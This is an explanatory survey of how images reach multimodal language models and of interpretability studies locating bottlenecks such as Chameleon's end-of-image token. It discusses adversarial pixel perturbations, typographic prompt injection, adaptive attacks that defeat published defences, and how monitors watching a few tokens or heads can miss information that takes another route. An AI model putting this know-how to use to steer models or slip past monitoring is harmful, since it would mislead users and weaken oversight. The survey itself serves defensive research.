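# Cross-modal bottlenecks in multimodal language models as points of attack and defence

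## How do images and sound reach a language model?

A multimodal language model accepts images, sound or video as well as text. Engineers build most of these models by taking a language model already trained on text and a second network already trained on pictures or recordings, then training a connection between the two. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these systems into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model's output depend on the encoder's.

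The *cross-modal channel* is the path through which an image or recording influences the text a model writes. A *bottleneck* is a point on this path that nearly all the non-text information must pass through. The channel matters for security because whoever supplies the image controls what enters the channel, and that person is often not the user. Models now process web pages, screenshots and email attachments that strangers made.

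### From pixels to an answer

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an open Google model with just under three billion parameters. The model is a convenient example because its channel has few parts. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a dog and asks what the dog is carrying.

The software first resizes the photograph to a fixed square, here 448×448 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 602,112 numbers. The *encoder*, the network that turns an image or recording into a sequence of vectors, then cuts the square into patches. PaliGemma's encoder is a version of SigLIP, a network of about 400 million parameters trained to match pictures to their captions. Its patches are 14 pixels on a side, according to *SigLIP 2* (2025), the report on SigLIP's successor. Since 448/14 = 32, the picture yields 32×32 = 1,024 patches of 588 numbers each. The encoder's layers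 mix information between patches, so each of the 1,024 output vectors describes its patch in the context of the whole picture.

These vectors have 1,152 entries. The language model, Gemma-2B, works with vectors of 2,048 entries (Gemma Team, *Gemma*, 2024), so a small network called the *projector* maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. In PaliGemma, the projector is a single linear layer, which is in effect one matrix multiplication. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) reports that a later PaliGemma of similar size has 400 million parameters in the encoder, about three billion in the language model and 2.66 million in the projector, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

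The linear layer performs surprisingly well for its size. Beyer and colleagues compared it with a projector that had an extra hidden layer, and the average scores after fine-tuning on benchmark tasks were almost identical, at 77.2 and 77.1. When they trained only the linear layer during the multimodal stage of training and kept all other weights fixed, the model still reached 70.7.

The projector outputs a sequence of 1,024 *image tokens*. An image token is a vector, or in some designs a code from a fixed list, that represents part of an image in the model's input. PaliGemma puts the image tokens first, then a marker for the start of the text, then the question. The language model then processes them all in the same way.

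It has 18 layers, and image and text tokens exchange information only through attention; everything else in a layer acts on each token separately. An *attention head* is a component that copies information from some tokens to others. For each token *i* the head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then adds to token *i* a mixture of the other tokens' values:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

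Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*. If the query of the question's last token matches the keys of the patches around the dog's mouth, that token's vector takes in information about those patches. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary. It picks a word piece, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

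PaliGemma is unusual in that its image tokens also attend to the question, so their vectors in later layers depend on what the user asked. When Beyer and colleagues blocked this attention, performance clearly dropped.

Sound reaches the model in much the same way, but through an audio encoder. The encoder produces vectors ordered in time rather than arranged on a grid. Their number usually grows with the length of the recording, whereas this version of PaliGemma turns every picture into exactly 1,024 tokens. Far less security research deals with sound than with images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

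### Three designs

PaliGemma belongs to a family whose best-known member is LLaVA. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, to the language model Vicuna with one trainable matrix. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with both networks frozen. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images, keeping the encoder frozen. The successor model, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a two-layer projector (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). Freezing the encoder matters for security because it leaves LLaVA with an unaltered copy of a network that anyone can download. PaliGemma's makers trained every part of their model, so its encoder differs somewhat from the public original.

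Flamingo, an earlier DeepMind model, keeps the image out of the text sequence altogether. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, passed the encoder's output through a "resampler", a small transformer that boils down any number of image vectors to exactly 64. They then inserted new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of the language model. In a cross-attention layer the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, so information flows from picture to text and never back. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), with α starting at zero. At the outset of training, then, the image has no effect at all, and the channel opens only as far as training raises α. (PaliGemma's projector likewise starts with all its weights at zero.)

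Meta's Chameleon has no projector. It uses a *discrete tokenizer*, an encoder that replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite codebook. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon, reports that a 512×512 image becomes 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and that these codes are part of the model's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. A single transformer learned from scratch to predict the next token in mixed sequences of words and image codes, so it can generate images as well as text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) calls models of this kind "native" multimodal models.

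### Four meanings of "narrow"

People who call the channel narrow may mean quite different things, and the differences decide what an attack or a defence can hope for.

In the plainest sense, a bottleneck is a single component that all the input must cross, and all three designs have one. Everything PaliGemma's language model receives about the photograph comes through the projector, and the same holds for Flamingo's resampler and Chameleon's tokenizer. A bottleneck remains even without the encoder. Beyer and colleagues built a version of PaliGemma that fed raw patches to the language model without an encoder. It worked but learned much less efficiently, and every patch still had to pass through a linear layer.

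A second meaning is *low information capacity*, meaning that the component can transmit only a limited number of distinct messages. PaliGemma's encoder emits 1,024 × 1,152 numbers at 16 bits each, or 18.9 million bits, almost four times the 4.8 million bits of the resized picture. This is an upper limit, and the encoder may well discard detail that captions never mention, since it learned from captions, but the architecture doesn't force it to. Chameleon's tokenizer has a much lower limit. It represents an image as 1,024 codes, each chosen from 8,192 options and so carrying at most 13 bits. A whole image therefore carries at most 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, roughly 470 times less than the input picture.

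Third, *a few tokens may carry the content*. PaliGemma supplies 1,024 image tokens, but the answer might depend on only a few of them. Serra and colleagues report something close to this in Chameleon, where a single token directly after the image carries much of the content. Designers can also reduce the number of tokens. Gemma 3, a more recent Google model family, averages the 4,096 patch vectors from an 896×896 image into 256 tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

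Token count is an unreliable measure of capacity. Beyer and colleagues shrank images to 224×224, enlarged them again to 448×448 and fed them to the higher-resolution model. The model received its usual 1,024 tokens, but the images held only as much detail as a quarter of the pixels could carry. On tasks where resolution matters, this produced about half of the gain that true 448×448 images bring, and the other half came from the extra detail in those images.

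Finally, *a few layers or heads may move the information*. Gemma-2B has 18 layers with 8 heads each, and any of these 144 heads could in principle copy information from image tokens to text tokens. Finding out how many do so requires experiments on the trained model. Flamingo's design partly settles this in advance, since only the inserted layers have access to the image.

A model can have a bottleneck in the first sense, a single crossing point, without having one in any of the other senses. PaliGemma has a single crossing point, but the capacity behind it is larger than the image, with a thousand tokens and 144 heads. Whether guarding only a few heads is enough therefore has to be tested empirically, even though everything goes through the projector.

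### Looking inside the channel

The experiments that could fill in that step work on activations. An *activation* is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. A 448×448 image becomes 1,024 tokens in PaliGemma's language model, which has 18 layers, so the image alone produces 1,024 × 18 activations. Three methods are common in these experiments.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as whether the picture contains a dog, from the activations at a given token and layer. If it succeeds, the information is present there, but the model may not use it.

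In a *knockout*, researchers block chosen tokens or attention heads and measure how much performance drops. Serra and colleagues set the attention weights between chosen groups of tokens to zero, across all heads in selected layers, then check how well the model still captions images or answers questions. A large drop shows that the blocked route mattered, but a small drop is harder to interpret because the same information may have travelled by another route.

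*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input to test what it causes. For example, a researcher runs the model on a picture of a cat, saves the activation at some token and layer, then runs the model on a picture of a dog, substituting the saved activation. If the model now writes about a cat, that activation carries the animal's identity. Serra and colleagues score the result by measuring the overlap between two next-token probability distributions, $\sum_i \min(q_i,p_i)$, where *q* comes from the patched run and *p* from the run that supplied the activation. The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

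Patching results can also have more than one explanation. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced PaliGemma's image activations in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4 of the same run. The output barely changed, with an average divergence from the normal output of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to text activations. They conclude that image activations change little as they pass through the model. That may be right, but overwriting the image activations would also have little effect if the text tokens had already collected what they needed from them before layer 15.

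### What attackers can do and what they know

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input computed to alter the model's output. Researchers usually limit its size with a *perturbation budget*, written ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

$$x'=x+\delta,\qquad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. People often don't notice such a change. But the limit applies to each value separately, and a 448×448 image has 602,112 values. A *typographic attack* has no such budget because it misleads the model with readable words placed in the image.

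The attacker's access to the model matters as much as size. In a *white-box attack* the attacker has the model's weights, and in a *black-box attack* the attacker does not. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines white-box attacks more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. White-box tests are useful because they show the worst case. *Transfer*, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was computed on, lies between the two. If attacks transfer reliably, keeping a model's weights secret gives it very little protection.

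Attackers also differ in their aims. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. A *prompt injection* consists of instructions hidden in material the model processes, which it follows as if the user had given them, and the victim is usually the user. The same kind of altered image can serve either aim, so it is worth checking which one an experiment tested before comparing its *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) with that of another experiment.

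An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A defence should be judged against such an attacker. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with attacks tailored to them, and that Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Many of those defences had looked sound against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them.

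### One target or one place to guard

Two opposed hypotheses follow from the single crossing point.

According to the first argument, the bottleneck favours the attacker, who has only one target. The language model can't check the encoder's vectors against a second view of the picture, so an attacker who can steer those vectors can steer everything downstream. Jain and colleagues argue similarly that encoders inherit the weaknesses of the vision and audio models they come from, and pass misleading features to the stage that combines them with text. NIST adds that an attack on one modality can compromise a multimodal model even when the other inputs are clean. If several products use the same public encoder, one successful attack might work against all of them.

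The second hypothesis is that the bottleneck favours the defender, who has only one place to guard because everything an attacker puts into a picture must pass through it. A defender could retrain a 400-million-parameter encoder to resist perturbations without changing the billions of parameters in the language model. A defender could also reduce what the bottleneck can carry, or monitor the projector's output activations and block suspicious ones.

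The attacker's and defender's versions do not require equally strong assumptions. The attacker's version requires the first kind of narrowness and an encoder that small changes can steer. The defender's version requires those changes to leave some trace at the crossing point that ordinary images lack, or a way to remove them with little effect on ordinary users. Low capacity would help the defender by leaving the attacker fewer messages to choose from. It would also help to find that a few tokens or heads carry the harmful part. Readable text in an image is a problem for any version of the defence, because the channel that lets a model read a street sign also carries an instruction written on the sign as legitimate content.

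Both hypotheses could be true of the same model, with an encoder that is easy to attack and is also the part that takes the fewest resources to defend. Telling them apart would require measuring how often an adaptive attacker succeeds with and without a given defence, and how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary images.

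## Is there really a narrow passage between image and text?

Even where the architecture allows a wide channel between image and text, a model may learn in training to use only a small part of it. The clearest evidence comes from Serra and colleagues, who found that Chameleon and a similar model, Emu3, pass much of what they extract from an image to the text through a single token.

### The end-of-image token

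Chameleon marks the end of every image with a special token. This token doesn't represent any part of the picture, but it can attend to all 1,024 image codes before it, and the question tokens after it can attend to it. It could therefore hold a summary of the image.

Serra and colleagues compared Chameleon (7 and 34 billion parameters) and Emu3 (8 billion) with four models built from pretrained language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. All of them have an end-of-image token. They first measured how text tokens divide their attention within the image. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token receives 40–50% of that attention in layers 2 to 6 and more than 15% in the second half of the network. In LLaVA, it receives 10–20% in the first half and less than 10% after that.

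A token can receive a lot of attention but hold little information about the image. The researchers tested what tokens contained using photographs of 100 kinds of animal. For each photograph, they found the 30 others with the most similar activations at a given token and layer, and measured what share showed the same animal. Guessing would give about 1%. The share was above 40% at Chameleon-7B's end-of-image token and above 25% at Emu3's. It was close to zero at Chameleon's last image code, although that code receives 66–86% of the attention in the middle and final layers. The other image codes hold information about the animal in early layers and gradually lose it after layer 10. LLaVA shows the opposite pattern, with over 40% at the ordinary image tokens and less than 10% at the end-of-image token in later layers.

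The main experiment ran two knockouts on 2,000 examples from each benchmark. The first stopped the text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token but left the rest of the image open to them. The second stopped them from attending to any of the image's own tokens and left only the end-of-image token open. VQAv2 consists of short questions about photographs. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, and the CIDEr metric scores each caption by its similarity to human-written ones.

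| Model | Knockout | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | none | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | all other image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | none | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| | all other image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | none | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
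| | all other image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Knocking out one token halves Chameleon-7B's score on questions and cuts its COCO captioning score by over 90%. Knocking out the other 1,024 tokens lowers its scores much less. The larger Chameleon depends on the single token just as heavily for captions, and its COCO score falls from 0.47 to 0.01 without it. LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U perform almost as well without that token, but they can't caption at all when the others are knocked out.

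But Chameleon-7B's last image code also matters. Blocking it alone lowers VQAv2 to 0.42 and COCO to 0.32, which is most of the drop caused by blocking all the image codes. The code may hold something other than the main object's identity. It's also possible that blocking it disrupts the model simply because the text tokens normally direct so much attention there.

Knockouts can clearly do more damage than removing the image. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) gave six other open models the VQAv2 questions without images, and the models still scored 39–43% by guessing. LLaVA's score of 0.00 is therefore too low to be explained by the loss of the image alone. The model may have refused to answer, or answered in the wrong format. Pixtral and VILA-U scored 0.37 and 0.39 after the same knockout, which is about what guessing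 would produce. The caption results are easier to trust because a model can't guess a caption.

Serra and colleagues write that in both native models the end-of-image token matters more than all the other image tokens together, but Emu3's results on VQAv2 contradict this. Its score falls to 0.48 without the end-of-image token and to 0.42 without the other image tokens. If Emu3 guesses without the picture about as well as the six models above, then blocking the other image tokens removed nearly everything the picture contributed, and blocking the end-of-image token removed about half. One possible reason is that a caption needs only the gist of a picture, which fits in one vector, while questions often concern details. The study also used a modified Emu3. The public versions specialise in either generating or understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the image generator to do both.

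### Swapping the summary

Activation patching avoids some of these difficulties because it inserts a vector the model itself produced. Serra and colleagues chose 20 animals in ten pairs, such as cheetah and bee-eater, with 100 photographs of each animal. They copied the end-of-image activation at one layer from the run on a photograph of one animal into the run on a photograph of the other, and had the model complete "This animal is a". They counted a switch whenever the model gave the first animal a higher probability than the animal in the second photograph.

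The answer switched in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. Overlap with the output for the first photograph, on the scale from 0 to 1, peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. All the image codes of the second photograph were still available to the text tokens, but in most cases the answer followed the one swapped-in vector instead. In LLaVA the same swap had no measurable effect at any layer.

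This is strong evidence that the end-of-image token controls which animal Chameleon names. It is weaker evidence about fine detail, and it doesn't show whether the token can carry a sentence written in the picture, which matters for a typographic attack. The researchers warn that manipulating this one token could strongly influence what the model writes, but they didn't test an attack. Patching overwrites the vector directly, but someone who supplies an image can change only the pixels. They would have to find pixels that lead the tokenizer and the early layers to produce the vector they want.

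One vector per layer is much easier for a defender to inspect than a thousand, but the models' reliance on the end-of-image token is learned, and a developer can remove it with a short round of fine-tuning. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 for a single pass over 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token from the text tokens. The models learned to get the information from other tokens. Their scores without the end-of-image token rose close to their normal scores, which stayed roughly constant. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left the dependence in place. A monitor that watches only this token would need to be checked again after any retraining that might change how image information reaches the text.

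### Why some models form a gate

Serra and colleagues propose three causes: training a model to produce images as well as text, training it from scratch on both, and using a tokenizer that records local visual detail rather than meaning. All three would keep the model's representations of images and text apart. This separation is visible in Chameleon, where the cosine similarity between image and text activations stays below 0.10 throughout the model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In LLaVA it rises to 0.5 in the late layers. If text tokens can't readily use the image codes, a token that translates them would be useful.

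Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no gate, so image generation can't be the whole explanation. VILA-U also uses discrete codes, so they can't be the whole explanation either. Both models started from a pretrained language model, and both use visual features from encoders that had learned to match pictures with text. Chameleon and Emu3 differ from them on both points, so the comparison can't show which one matters. The comparison also includes only two model families with a gate.

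A more recent open model could help separate the two. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a system that adds discrete image codes to the vocabulary of an existing text model. Its tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, and a marker closes each image, much as in Emu3. If knockouts revealed a gate in this model, that would show a gate can form without training from scratch.

Many other models that both read and generate images have moved away from this design. According to *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 process text and images in one shared transformer, while BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 use separate transformer blocks connected by attention. All four generate images by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into an image in small steps. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) goes further and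 feeds raw image patches into the model without a pretrained encoder or an image tokenizer. Serra and colleagues tested no native model with continuous image vectors or a diffusion decoder, so new experiments are needed to show whether their result applies to these systems.

### A minority of tokens in LLaVA

LLaVA relies on some image tokens more than others, though no single token stands in for the whole picture. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 576 image tokens. For each question, they ranked these tokens by how much attention they received from the text, then blocked the text from attending to some of them. Performance stayed stable when they blocked the 90% with the least attention, but blocking the 10% with the most, about 58 tokens, cut the score on TextVQA, a benchmark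 of questions about writing in photographs, by more than half.

That is a narrow passage of a sort, and it is one reason engineers can discard image tokens to save computing time. But the 58 tokens differ for each picture and question, so a defender can't pick them in advance. The experiment also doesn't show that nine-tenths of the picture is irrelevant to the answer, because the blocked tokens were still visible to the other image tokens, which may have contained some of the blocked content by the time the text tokens attended to them.

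### A band of layers in the middle

The passage might also be narrow in depth, with image information reaching the text only in certain layers. Palacios and colleagues tested this in seven open models. For a chosen range of layers, they copied the image vectors through unchanged and stopped the text tokens from attending to them. After that range, the text tokens could attend to the image again. They averaged the results over six benchmarks and rescaled them so that 1 is the normal model's score and 0 is its score with no image.

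When the image skipped the first six layers, the models in the main comparison kept more than 90% of their performance. The image was still available in every later layer, so this result shows only that these models make little use of the first six layers for images. Performance fell to the no-image level only when the image skipped about half the network. On text-only tasks, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers brought the same models close to guessing. The usual explanation is that early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, which image vectors don't need because an encoder has already processed them.

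Skipping five layers at a time showed where the image matters most. Performance fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Skipping five layers at the very beginning or end of the network did not reduce performance.

Palacios and colleagues placed this band at layers 6–16 of 32 in LLaVA and 8–25 of 36 in OneVision, about a third to a half of the network. They then applied visual instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions about images, to these layers alone. The models reached 98.9% and 100.4% of the scores from training all layers. Training only the layers outside the band gave 93.7% and 98.0%. The middle layers are better suited to the task, but the others can be trained to do most of it.

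Llama-3.2-Vision-90B showed the clearest concentration. In this model, as in Flamingo, image information reaches the text only through cross-attention layers, which are placed at regular intervals through the network. The model scored 103.5% of its normal performance with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 switched on, and 39.5% with only the others on. The study's other six models keep 41–52% of their average score when they get no image, though on a larger set of benchmarks, so the outer cross-attention layers probably contribute very little by themselves. A defender with this architecture would know which layers to inspect, and could switch off the outer ones with little loss of ordinary performance.

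### A few heads suffice, but many can help

Within a layer, attention heads copy information from the image to the text, and defence would be easier if only a few heads did this. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, looked for such heads in ten open models. The models had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. The researchers measured the logit of the correct word, which is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities.

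They first disabled one head at a time, replacing the image information it receives with an average over 100 other images. This had little effect. In 80% of cases, none of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the difference. Either the work is spread over many heads, or other heads compensate when one is disabled.

To tell which heads matter together, they disabled a random 75% of the heads, recorded the logit, and repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

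$$\hat\pi(x)=\sum_n \theta_n x_n+b$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head *n* is working and 0 if it is disabled, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted logit on a scale from 0 (all heads disabled) to 1 (all working), and $\theta_n$ is the estimated contribution of head *n*. This simple sum explained between 77% and 92% of the variance, depending on the model. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Pictures of the same kind of object tended to depend on the same heads, whether they were photos, sketches or clip art.

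Kim and colleagues then used their ranking to measure how many of the top heads must be on to restore 80% of the logit when all the others are off, and how many must be off to bring the logit below 20% when all the others are on. The second number was much larger than the first, and the gap widened in bigger models. A small set of heads is therefore enough to name the object, but when that set is removed, the remaining heads can do much of the same work. The second number is the relevant one for anyone hoping to stop harmful content by switching off a few heads, and its growth in bigger models makes that defence harder.

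The ranking also differed from one based on attention to the image, which showed no significant correlation with a head's contribution. Some heads in the early layers of the LLaVA models attend strongly to the image but contribute almost nothing.

The passage was narrower at the receiving tokens than at the heads. The image information went mainly to the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the assistant's answer, and hardly at all to the words of the question. Letting only those last tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 82% in Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. These percentages come from runs with only the most important heads active, on photographs that each show one main object. There is now evidence that the same few tokens often don't suffice for harder tasks.

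### More than one route to the answer

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that image information can reach the last token of the prompt by two routes. It can pass there directly from the image tokens, or it can pass first to the words of the question and from them to the last token. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the key experiments on InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 and larger Qwen3-VL models of up to 32 billion parameters.

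Their main method was patching with pairs of images that call for different answers to the same question. While the model processed one image, they replaced its question tokens' activations in every layer with those from the other image. If the answer matched the image being processed, the model was using the direct route, and if it matched the other image, the model was using the route through the text.

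The result depended on the task. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to name an object in a natural photograph, 97% of its answers followed the image. When it had to say where two objects were relative to each other, 91% followed the question tokens. For the position of a single object, the model used the direct route in every test with simple coloured shapes, but 90% of its answers followed the question tokens with natural photographs. Including a list of possible answers in the prompt also moved object naming partly onto the route through the text.

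This fits what Kim and colleagues found with a one-word naming task, where the question's words received hardly any image information. It also suggests that their account of which parts of the text receive image information holds for that kind of task but not for questions about spatial relations.

When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, accuracy on object naming didn't fall, even though patching had shown that the model normally uses this route. The other route, through the question tokens, took over. They then replaced the picture with random noise and kept only the question tokens' activations from the original photograph, and the model still named the object correctly in 82% of cases. They conclude that a knockout can reveal what a model *could* do without a component, which may differ from what it normally does.

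That conclusion applies to much of the evidence above. A model that can work without its first six layers for images might still use them in normal operation. The Chameleon result is better supported, because knockout and patching both point to the same token. The model performs badly without the end-of-image token, and swapping the token's content changes the answer.

The second route also makes defence harder in practice. On spatial tasks, once the question tokens have taken in the image information they need, patching the image tokens no longer changes the answer. A monitor that checks only image tokens in late layers could therefore be checking vectors that no longer affect the answer. Blocking one route may shift the information to the other, although this is not always possible. Preventing the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy on spatial relations in natural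 photographs by 35 percentage points.

### PaliGemma's late layers

PaliGemma might seem to have a sharper bottleneck late in the network. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that it processes the text first and retrieves information from the image only in the last few of its 18 layers. Besides the patching result already described, they report that the final prompt token's attention to each image token rises from 0.0002–0.0009 in most layers to a peak of 0.0013 at layer 16. An average text token receives about 0.005.

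These averages are per token, and there are 1,024 image tokens, so an average of 0.0005 means that the image receives about half of the final token's attention. The peak value would give a total of 1.33, but attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so the calculation must differ in some way from its description.

The patching evidence doesn't point clearly to the last layers either. Inserting early image activations into the middle layers changed the output by a divergence of 0.89, more than four times the change from inserting them into the late layers. If PaliGemma used the image mainly at the end, we would expect the reverse. The text tokens seem to receive much of their image information before the late layers.

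Shanbhag and colleagues also disabled the heads that attend most to the image and had another model, Gemma 3, judge the answers. It judged 83% of captions accurate with all heads active, 81% without the top 5, 78% without the top 10 and 66% without the top 20. For questions, the corresponding figures were 68%, 72%, 72% and 68%. The paper is inconsistent about how many heads were disabled. Its method section lists 5, 20 and 50, its description of the results lists 5, 10 and 50, and the scores are for 5, 10 and 20.

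The experiments used only 100–200 samples. With 100 samples, a score of 68% has a standard error of almost five points, so the improvement on questions could easily be chance. The 17-point fall in captioning is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that those 20 heads carry something captioning depends on. But the researchers chose the heads by their attention to the image, which Kim and colleagues found to be a poor guide, so other heads may matter more.

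### Which designs are narrow, and where

All of these models have a single crossing point between the image and the language model. They differ on the other three meanings of "narrow", and much of the table is still blank.

| Design | Low capacity | Few tokens | Few layers or heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Yes, through discrete codes | Yes for captions; for questions, clear in Chameleon but not in Emu3 | Unknown |
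| LLaVA and similar models | No | A minority, which changes with the picture and question | A third to a half of the layers; a few heads suffice, with many in reserve |
| PaliGemma | No | Unknown | Weak evidence for late layers; heads unclear |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | No | Unknown | Yes for layers, with the middle cross-attention layers doing nearly all the work; heads unknown |
| Native models with diffusion or raw patches | No | Unknown | Unknown |

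The idea of a narrow passage is thus right for captioning in Chameleon and Emu3, but mostly wrong for the LLaVA family, the template for many open models. A defender of a LLaVA-type model can still guard the projector, but after that the image information spreads across so many tokens and heads that monitoring or removing a small set of them is not sure to catch all of it.

Closed frontier models are a larger gap than any in the table. Every experiment in this section needed the model's weights or activations, but customers of a closed model normally get only its output. The largest model tested has 90 billion parameters. A developer's statement that a model is "natively multimodal" doesn't help much. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) uses the term both for models that take in several kinds of input and write only text and for models that generate images, and it covers designs that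 merge the modalities at different depths. A company could run Serra and colleagues' knockouts on its own model, but until one publishes the results, outsiders can't know whether the most widely used models have a gate like Chameleon's, a broad channel like LLaVA's, or some other arrangement.

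## Why can a small change to an image control what the model writes?

Changing one pixel value by 4/255 has almost no effect on a model. But an image contains a great many pixel values, and an attacker who has the model's weights can choose the direction of every change so that the effects add up.

### Adding up small changes

A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP encoders, has 150,528 pixel values, which we scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each value by at most ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157.

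The attacker's best move is to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. Each change then pushes the total in the same direction. With *m* for the size of the weights and *n* for the number of pixel values, the total shifts by

$$\varepsilon m n=\frac{4}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 23.6$$

If the attacker picks the directions at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is only

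$$\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}=\frac{4}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.06$$

Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel value, but one shifts the total 388 times as far as the other. If the model converts its total to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 23.6 multiplies the odds of "cat" by about 18 billion, while a shift of 0.06 changes them by about 6%. The gap is wider for larger images. PaliGemma's 448×448 images have four times as many values, so with weights of the same size, the coordinated shift would be four times as large and the random one only twice as large.

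Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear model above, whereas other researchers had suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. They tested the idea with an attack that treats a network as if it were linear. The attack estimates whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the network's error, then changes all the values by ε at once.

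For a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel value could change by a quarter of its full range, which is a lot, but those images have only 784 pixel values. On a full-size photograph, which has many more, changing each value by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network.

Another of their experiments confirms that coordination matters in deep networks too. A network that classifies handwritten digits got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Training it on images with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training it on attacked images reduced the rate to 17.9%.

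The linear explanation is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight line from an image to its attacked version. The output was significantly nonlinear even within the attack's small budget, and more so than along a random direction. The toy model shows why the number of pixel values matters, but it can't predict how far a real network's output will move.

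Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a more recent explanation that doesn't need linearity. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a concept. For CLIP, they started from random noise and altered it until the encoder's similarity score for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for simple phrases. They estimated that the resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A phrase of random letters gave much the same result.

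If the images that CLIP matches to a bedroom extend in almost every direction, any photograph should be close to one of them. The high number of directions may partly reflect the method, since random noise varies in every direction before the search begins. But the result does show that a search can start from almost any noise image and find a match.

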